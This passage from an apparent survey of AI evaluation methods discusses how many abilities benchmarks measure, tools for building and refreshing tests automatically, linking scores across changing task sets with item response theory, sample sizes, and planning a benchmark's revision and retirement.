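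The predictive test hides one benchmark and predicts its scores from the other 11. Zhu compared predictions based on the models' average scores with predictions based on three factors. For the economic benchmarks, the average explained 77% of the variation and the three factors explained 81%. Using the three factors cut the mean squared error by about a sixth, a statistically significant reduction. So although the structural test found one ability, the three factors contain useful information that the average misses.

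Zhu explains that, with only 96 configurations, the structural test can distinguish a second factor from noise only if the factor is fairly large, whereas a small gain in prediction is easier to detect. The predictive result held for the linear methods that predicted best, but reversed for methods based on decision trees. Three factors also helped to predict most of the other eight benchmarks, so the result doesn't show that economic tasks are special. Zhu didn't hide all four economic benchmarks at once, which would have better tested whether evaluators could do without them.

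Separate benchmarks can still be useful given both results. A prediction that explains 77% of the variation still has a typical error of almost half a standard deviation. If scores on a benchmark had a standard deviation of 15 points, the prediction would typically be off by about seven points, more than the gap between many leading models. An index can show roughly how good a model is, but a buyer choosing between two similar models still needs a test of the job the model will do.

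Whether to correct for model size or release date depends on the purpose. Newer and larger models are more capable, so the correction removes real progress along with a misleading trend. It is useful for choosing between models released in the same month, but it would hide part of what someone tracking progress over several years wants to measure.

### Whether these findings extend to the new abilities

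Most of this evidence comes from text. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) is an exception, because it gives agents research tasks on the inner workings of language models. Its overall scores had a rank correlation of 0.80 with Artificial Analysis' general index, but the comparison covered only four models, and random ordering would produce a correlation at least that high one time in six. For two of its component skills, the correlation was only 0.40.

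| Analysis | Generating media | Operating a computer through the screen | Open research tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desai and colleagues | No | No | No |
| Kearns | No | No | No |
| Zhu | No | No, but some command-line and tool tasks | No |
| Epoch AI | None listed | Yes | None listed |
| *SAEScientist-Bench* | No | No | Yes, with four models |

Zhu even had to leave out the only benchmark with images, because too few of the models had a score on it.

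Media generation is especially hard to include in a factor analysis. The analysis needs scores from the same systems on every test, and many image and video generators can't answer written questions. Text benchmarks therefore can't replace tests of these systems, whatever the general factor among language models turns out to be.

Media generation may not be a single ability either. In the PVBench video results given earlier, the rank correlation between visual quality and physics across the six models works out to only 0.07. With so few models, the true correlation could be much higher, but these results don't show the strong agreement found among text benchmarks.

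Models can also rank differently on computer use and research. Claude Opus 5 led GPT-5.6 Sol by about eight points on OSWorld 2.0, but trailed it by about eight points on Into the Unknown, the benchmark of follow-up papers, on the conditions other than integrity. The judge for Into the Unknown was another OpenAI model, which may have favoured GPT-5.6 Sol. One reversal is also too little evidence to determine how many abilities there are. Evaluators could get a much better answer by running 30 or more models on several desktop and research benchmarks with different scoring methods, though this would be expensive at current prices.

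### Starting from a theory of the ability

Correlations can show that two benchmarks differ, but not which of them measures "computer use". Jo and Wilson argue that evaluators should first state what they mean by an ability, because the same answers can support different conclusions. They gave seven open models eight language tasks and analysed the results under four theories. One Qwen model had the same accuracy on two tasks, but its estimated ability under item response theory was lower on the task with easier questions.

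The other two theories break ability into skills. Under one, poor social reasoning was the only possible reason for a model to do badly at recommending films. Under the other, a lack of world knowledge was also a possible reason, and the estimates of social reasoning were much higher, even though the models' answers were the same. The same ambiguity arises in a desktop benchmark when an agent files the wrong expense claim, because it may have misread the receipt, misunderstood the rules or clicked the wrong button.

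Jo and Wilson ask evaluators to report what a higher score is supposed to mean, which skills the tasks need, and which sources of variation the test ignores. They don't claim that any one theory is correct, and they ask evaluators to check whether the conclusions hold under other plausible theories. They also answer two objections. Some developers only want a quick signal that a change has helped, and others care only whether a score predicts results in real use. Jo and Wilson accept both aims but reply that people often reuse such scores to make broader claims. That reply is fair, though an employer who has tested an agent on the company's own expense claims may not need a theory of why it succeeds.

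The harder objection is that theories of ability are disputed. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) note in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that psychologists still find theories of human cognition hard to establish after decades of work. It is also unclear whether such theories apply to language models. People can even disagree about what they want to measure. Branford and Kraft (2026) give the example of mathematical ability in *The Benchmark Trap*. A software engineer might define it as accuracy in a particular application, while a cognitive scientist might want to compare the model's abilities with a person's.

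Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend matching the claim to the evidence. They discuss ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising objects in photographs. When researchers collected new photographs by the same method, models did about 11% to 14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same. ImageNet is therefore stronger evidence of which model is better than of how often a model will be right. The builders of a desktop benchmark could take the same approach without a full theory of computer use. They could define the jobs they cover, claim only that one agent completes more of them than another, and test whether that ranking holds on a fresh set of similar jobs.

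## Methods for building and renewing evaluations faster

Testing whether a ranking holds on new desktop tasks requires building those tasks, which can take people months. Several projects from 2026 automate part of this work, and others plan from the start to replace a benchmark's tasks regularly. These methods save effort but add new sources of scoring error.

### Turning screen recordings into a working test

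Researchers often can't get access to the software that hospitals and companies use, but they may have videos of people using it. *Screen2Bench* (Maheshwari, Dhole and colleagues, 2026) describes a Stanford system that builds a test from one to ten such recordings. The system is a plugin for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and divides the work among several AI agents.

A script saves an image of each new screen in a recording of the application, groups similar screens and reads their text. Builder agents then write a working copy of the application. Separate critic agents compare the copy with the recording and list differences for the builders to fix. A crawler clicks through the copy to check that it can reach every recorded screen.

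Other agents write the tasks. Each task has a checker and a "golden path", a list of clicks and entries that completes it. In one task, the agent must decide where to send a denied insurance claim. The denial code suggests a clinical appeal, but the billed procedure doesn't match the diagnosis, so the claim needs a coding review. To test the checker, the system replays the golden path, which the checker must accept, and then several wrong runs, which it must reject. Some contain an incorrect value, some reverse the decision, and some change nothing. Programmers similarly plant errors in software to see whether their tests catch them.

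Maheshwari and colleagues tried the system on three simulated healthcare applications. They built each application twice with the plugin and twice with Claude Code alone, from the same recordings and request. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 5.5, listing the plugin's result first. Text match compares the wording and position of text on the copied and original screens, on a scale from 0 to 1.

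| Measure | Prior authorization | Appeals and denials | Medical equipment orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text match | 0.75 / 0.34 | 0.88 / 0.59 | 0.78 / 0.64 |
| Working tasks | 13 of 15 / 2 of 14 | 12 of 13 / 4 of 19 | 12 of 12 / 0 of 13 |
| Entered values that a check verifies | 100% / 82% | 100% / 77% | 100% / 63% |

Of the 40 tasks built with the plugin, 37 worked, compared with 6 of 46 built without it. A separate script tested the tasks by replaying correct and incorrect runs. Neither method had access to the script, but the plugin runs similar checks while it builds, so this test favors the plugin. The paper also reports that the plugin won 71 of 72 comparisons, but all 72 reuse the same 12 builds, so they provide less evidence than 72 independent comparisons would.

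A copy includes only what appeared in the recordings. If an agent takes a sensible route that nobody recorded, it may reach a dead end and fail a task it could have done in the real program. The fidelity measures compare screens, so they can't show whether an agent's score on the copy predicts its score on the original. Running the same agents on both would show this, and it should be feasible because the three originals come from an existing benchmark. Recordings of real hospital software also raise a privacy problem because Claude Code sends the images to the model's provider. Maheshwari and colleagues recommend recording demonstration versions with invented patients.

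### Letting an AI agent design the scorer

Rosset and colleagues tested whether an AI agent could have designed the Universal Verifier, their judge for web tasks. Its human designer took three weeks. They deleted the verifier's roughly 2,000 lines of instructions and asked Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, to write new ones. The agent still had the surrounding code and a description of the main design principles. After each change, it measured the verifier's agreement with people on 140 labelled runs, and it had to undo any change that increased false positives.

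Rosset and colleagues report that the agent reached 70% of the expert's quality in about a day, 5% of the time the expert took. The approximate kappas they give, 0.55 for the agent and 0.7 for the expert, put the figure closer to 80%. The agent made small, cautious edits and missed the large structural changes that had helped the expert most. When it started from the expert's finished version instead, it improved that version. Its most useful change gave the verifier the rubric score before the final verdict. If a run had earned at least 95% of the points, the verifier had to name a specific serious problem before it could fail the run.

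The experiment suggests that an expert should find the design and an agent should tune it. But the agent tuned and scored the verifier on the same 140 runs, so some of the improvement may not carry over to new ones. Chance also affected which changes the agent kept, because the verifier's kappa varied by about 0.03 between repeated measurements of the same version. After repeating one measurement, the agent found that an earlier version had scored well partly by chance, and it accepted a change that it had previously rejected. Testing the final version on labelled runs that the agent had never used would give a fairer estimate, but people would still have to label those runs, as they did the first 140.

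### Fresh prompts for image generators

Developers can tune an image model to a published list of prompts, so Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced the list with a prompt generator in *DynT2I-Eval*. They broke 14,845 detailed image descriptions into parts such as subject, surroundings, lighting and camera angle. To test whether images match their prompts, the generator combines a subject with a condition, such as a count or spatial relation, and one supporting detail. A language model turns the combination into a natural prompt, with a checklist of what the picture must show. The rules allow about a trillion combinations.

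The system gives two models the same 15 prompts and compares their pictures one prompt at a time, because the prompts keep changing and average scores from different weeks wouldn't be comparable. The results update each model's rating and its uncertainty. The leaderboard shows the rating minus three times the uncertainty, so a model with a rating of 1,369 and an uncertainty of 56 appears at 1,201. A new model's rating usually settles after about 30 rounds, or 450 images. These ratings are relative, so they can't show that image models have improved as a group unless old models stay in the comparison.

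To test whether fresh prompts reduce the benefit of tuning, Wang and colleagues tried 26 settings of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on one set of 500 prompts, then on three fresh sets. The setting with the highest VQAScore on the first set ranked 23rd, 21st and 22nd on the others. For another model, FLUX.2-klein-4B, the winning setting still ranked between third and sixth of 24 on the fresh sets, but did no better than the default.

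So gains from tuning on one set of prompts may disappear on another. The first result is odd, though, because a setting that won purely by luck should come around 13th on average, not near the bottom every time. The test also changed only the models' settings, not their training. A developer could train a model on a million prompts from the same generator, and testing with fresh prompts of the same kind wouldn't reveal this.

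New prompts don't correct the automatic judges' errors. The judges matched people's verdicts in 80.7% of 450 comparisons, and a judge that is never updated could agree with people less often as image models change.

*DynEval* (Marjit, Baiju and colleagues, 2026) has a similar name but renews the questions instead of the prompts. It trains small vision-language models to write questions about each prompt and image and then answer them. The models learned from 250,000 evaluations by a much larger model, without any human ratings. On seven datasets that people had rated, the better version's rank correlation with the human ratings ranged from 0.49 to 0.80, and it beat every other method on five of them.

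A scorer trained this way can inherit the larger model's mistakes. It also covers crowded images less well. The overlap between its questions and the larger model's fell from 0.89 for images with up to five objects to 0.70 for images with 16 to 20. Because the questions about image quality depend on what each image shows, two image models can be scored on different questions for the same prompt.

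### Pools of tasks that keep changing

Language models are less reliable at proposing long computer tasks. Their proposals for OSWorld 2.0 often had unrealistic files or unrelated steps. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) instead uses projects that professionals had already completed, collected with help from more than 250 experts. The benchmark has 1,490 tasks in 55 fields. Applying a colour filter to a video is too small a task to qualify, but moving a running cheetah from one video into another is suitable because the agent has to track the animal, cut it out and match the colours.

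Reviewers screen each proposal, engineers turn it into a runnable task, and other experts check the reference answer and scoring. Many tasks have a condition that the agent must meet to get any credit. For example, instructions for a cutting machine score zero if the tool would collide with something, even if the shape is accurate.

Only 150 of the tasks are public. Sun and colleagues plan to periodically move private tasks into the public set and retire old ones, so developers have less time to tune their systems to any public task. In the mid-2026 results, the best setup, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness, fully completed 24.0% of the public tasks, and no setup completed more than 2.6% of the hardest group. Newer models would probably do better.

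This approach depends on experts supplying new tasks for years, and on reviewers keeping up with them. When the paper came out, 323 of the 1,490 tasks were still waiting for quality control. The private tasks may not stay fully private, because testing a closed model usually means sending them to its developer's servers. Dong and colleagues agree that updating the task pool helps keep a benchmark from going stale, but point out that every change to the tasks, environments or graders needs a version label so that readers can tell whether the agent or the test has changed.

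### Making scores from different task sets comparable

School exams have the same problem, because each year's paper is different. Examiners solve it with anchor items, questions that appear in more than one version. If this year's students do better on the anchors but worse on everything else, the other questions have probably become harder.

Suppose a benchmark keeps 400 anchors and replaces its other tasks. Model A takes the old version and scores 60% on the anchors and 70% on the other tasks. Model B takes the new version and scores 70% on the anchors and 62% on the other tasks. The simple formula from item response theory can be rearranged to give the gap between a model's ability θ and a task's difficulty b from its success rate p:

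θ − b = ln(p / (1 − p))

If we assume for simplicity that the tasks within each group are equally difficult, and set the anchors' difficulty to 0, A's ability is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 and B's is ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. A scored 70% on the old tasks, so their difficulty is 0.41 − 0.85 = −0.44. B would have scored 1 / (1 + e^−(0.85 + 0.44)) = 78% on them, eight points more than A. Comparing the raw scores of 70% and 62% would have put A, the weaker model, ahead.

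With 400 anchors, B's ten-point lead on them is about three standard errors, but with 50 it would be only about one. If the anchors, which have been in use longest, had leaked into B's training data, B would look more able than it is, and the new tasks would look harder than they are.

Anchors also become less useful as models improve. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) warns that they measure a model's ability poorly when it falls outside the range of the models used to calibrate them. A model that passes every anchor could be slightly or vastly better than the previous model. The paper's method then generates new items near the limit of the model's ability and adds them to the same scale.

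Another problem is that few models are available for calibration. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) notes that human tests typically have thousands of test-takers, while AI evaluations have many more questions and far fewer models. On one safety benchmark, the 25 questions that seemed best at separating models kept only 28% of their estimated separating power when the analysis was repeated on another split of the data. Adding statistical assumptions that discourage extreme estimates raised this to 68%.

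Evaluators can give both versions of a test to the same test-takers, which exam boards can rarely do. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) links groups of questions by having every model answer all of them. XLANG Lab did something similar when it reran a range of agents on the repaired OSWorld. This is probably the best method when the old models are still available and runs are cheap. For expensive agent tasks, it may be more practical to keep some old tasks in the new version. For example, *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) keeps all 46 tasks from the first version and adds 31. The old tasks could serve as anchors, except for any whose difficulty changed when the builders repaired defects.

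*Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) goes further and puts entirely different benchmarks on one ability scale, with a separate curve for each benchmark. Its basic version assumes that all benchmarks rank models in the same order, so it needs a correction for a model that is unusually good or bad at one kind of task.

### How many tasks it takes to tell 80% from 83%

Suppose two models would score 80% and 83% on an unlimited supply of similar tasks, and each takes its own random sample of n tasks. The standard error of the difference is

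SE = √( (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.83 × 0.17) / n ) = √( 0.301 / n )

To be statistically significant at the usual 95% level, the gap has to be at least 1.96 standard errors. Setting 1.96 × SE equal to 0.03 gives n = 0.301 × (1.96 / 0.03)², or about 1,285 tasks per model. With that many tasks, the test would detect a true three-point difference only about half the time, because the observed gap is as likely to fall below three points as above. To detect it 80% of the time, the gap has to be 2.8 standard errors, which takes about 2,600 tasks per model.

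Testing both models on the same tasks reduces the number of tasks needed, because only those on which the models differ affect the comparison. If only the better model succeeds on 8% of tasks and only the weaker one on 5%, about 1,100 tasks are enough for the same 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Running 1,100 tasks is easy for a quiz but not for long desktop jobs. OSWorld 2.0 has 108 tasks, and at $72 per task, running 1,100 would cost about $79,000 per agent. Repeating the same 108 tasks reduces the effect of random variation between runs, but it can't show how the agent would do on other tasks. A small benchmark of long jobs can still detect large differences between agents, and its builders should report the smallest difference it can reliably detect.

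An evaluation can use fewer tasks if they are balanced across task types. *SkillHorizon* (2026) measured this with Gemini 3.8 Flash, which completed 42.6% of 500 finance tasks. In balanced samples of 50 tasks, the middle 90% of success rates ran from 36.0% to 48.0%. Simple random samples of the same size would have given a range nearly twice as wide. With 300 balanced tasks, the range narrowed to 41.0% to 44.3%. These figures understate the uncertainty for new tasks, because every sample came from the same 500.

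### Planning for revision and retirement

Akhtar and colleagues recommend that builders plan for a benchmark's whole life while they design it. They advise making the test large or hard enough to distinguish between models, refreshing it periodically, publishing uncertainty and the spread of top scores, and deciding in advance when to revise, expand or retire the benchmark. The advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is mostly indirect, because no experiment has compared benchmarks that follow such rules with ones that don't.

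Version labels should cover the harness and the judge model too. Builders can often rescore saved responses after correcting a few answer keys, but they have to run the models again if they change an instruction or a website.

People should also regularly check a sample of verdicts. If they check 100 random verdicts and find no errors, the true error rate is probably below 3%. Item response theory can help them find specific faults. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) describes work by Land and Bikel that uses it to identify likely labelling errors and ambiguous questions. For example, a question that weak models get right and strong ones get wrong should be rechecked. But this method can miss a question that every model fails because the answer key is wrong, so auditors also need to check a random sample.

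Builders could retire a benchmark when the top five models have been statistically indistinguishable for six months and a human audit confirms that the leading models can do the task. The audit is needed because published scores can be wrong. GenEval's scorer reported clear differences between models that people rated almost equally, so a rule based only on scores would have kept the benchmark in use. After the audit, builders can still use the benchmark to check that new models haven't lost the ability.

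### Who sets standards and who pays

Official guidance so far, such as the 2026 documents from NIST and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, mostly helps people run and report automatic tests consistently. The UK AI Security Institute maintains Inspect, free software for running evaluations, which can save builders from writing their own. Research coalitions have studied how benchmarks age in more depth. One of them, the Evaluating Evaluations Coalition, produced the study by Akhtar and colleagues, which discloses that some coalition members had contributed to models in the analysis.

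Funding is harder to find for tests of abilities that AI systems don't have yet. A company has little to advertise when every model scores zero, and academics may struggle to publish a test that no system can attempt. Public funders and charities seem more likely to pay. The US National Library of Medicine partly funded Screen2Bench, although it tests abilities that agents already have.

Instead of a finished benchmark, funders could pay for environments, human baselines and a scorer tested on human work and planted errors. The hardest group of tasks in *Agents' Last Exam* is a partial example, since most agents complete none of them. Builders who start early may guess wrong about how people will use the ability, and a checker that no agent has passed may be impossible to pass.

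Nobody has yet shown that any of these methods shortens the delay between a new ability and a trusted test of it. The clearest time saving came from a scorer that took one day instead of three weeks, but it was worse than the expert's and learned from existing human labels. Researchers can add a new image model to DynT2I-Eval quickly, but only because the test already exists. To test whether the methods shorten the delay, researchers would have to record when systems first showed an ability and when an audited test of it became available, then compare projects that used these methods with projects that didn't.
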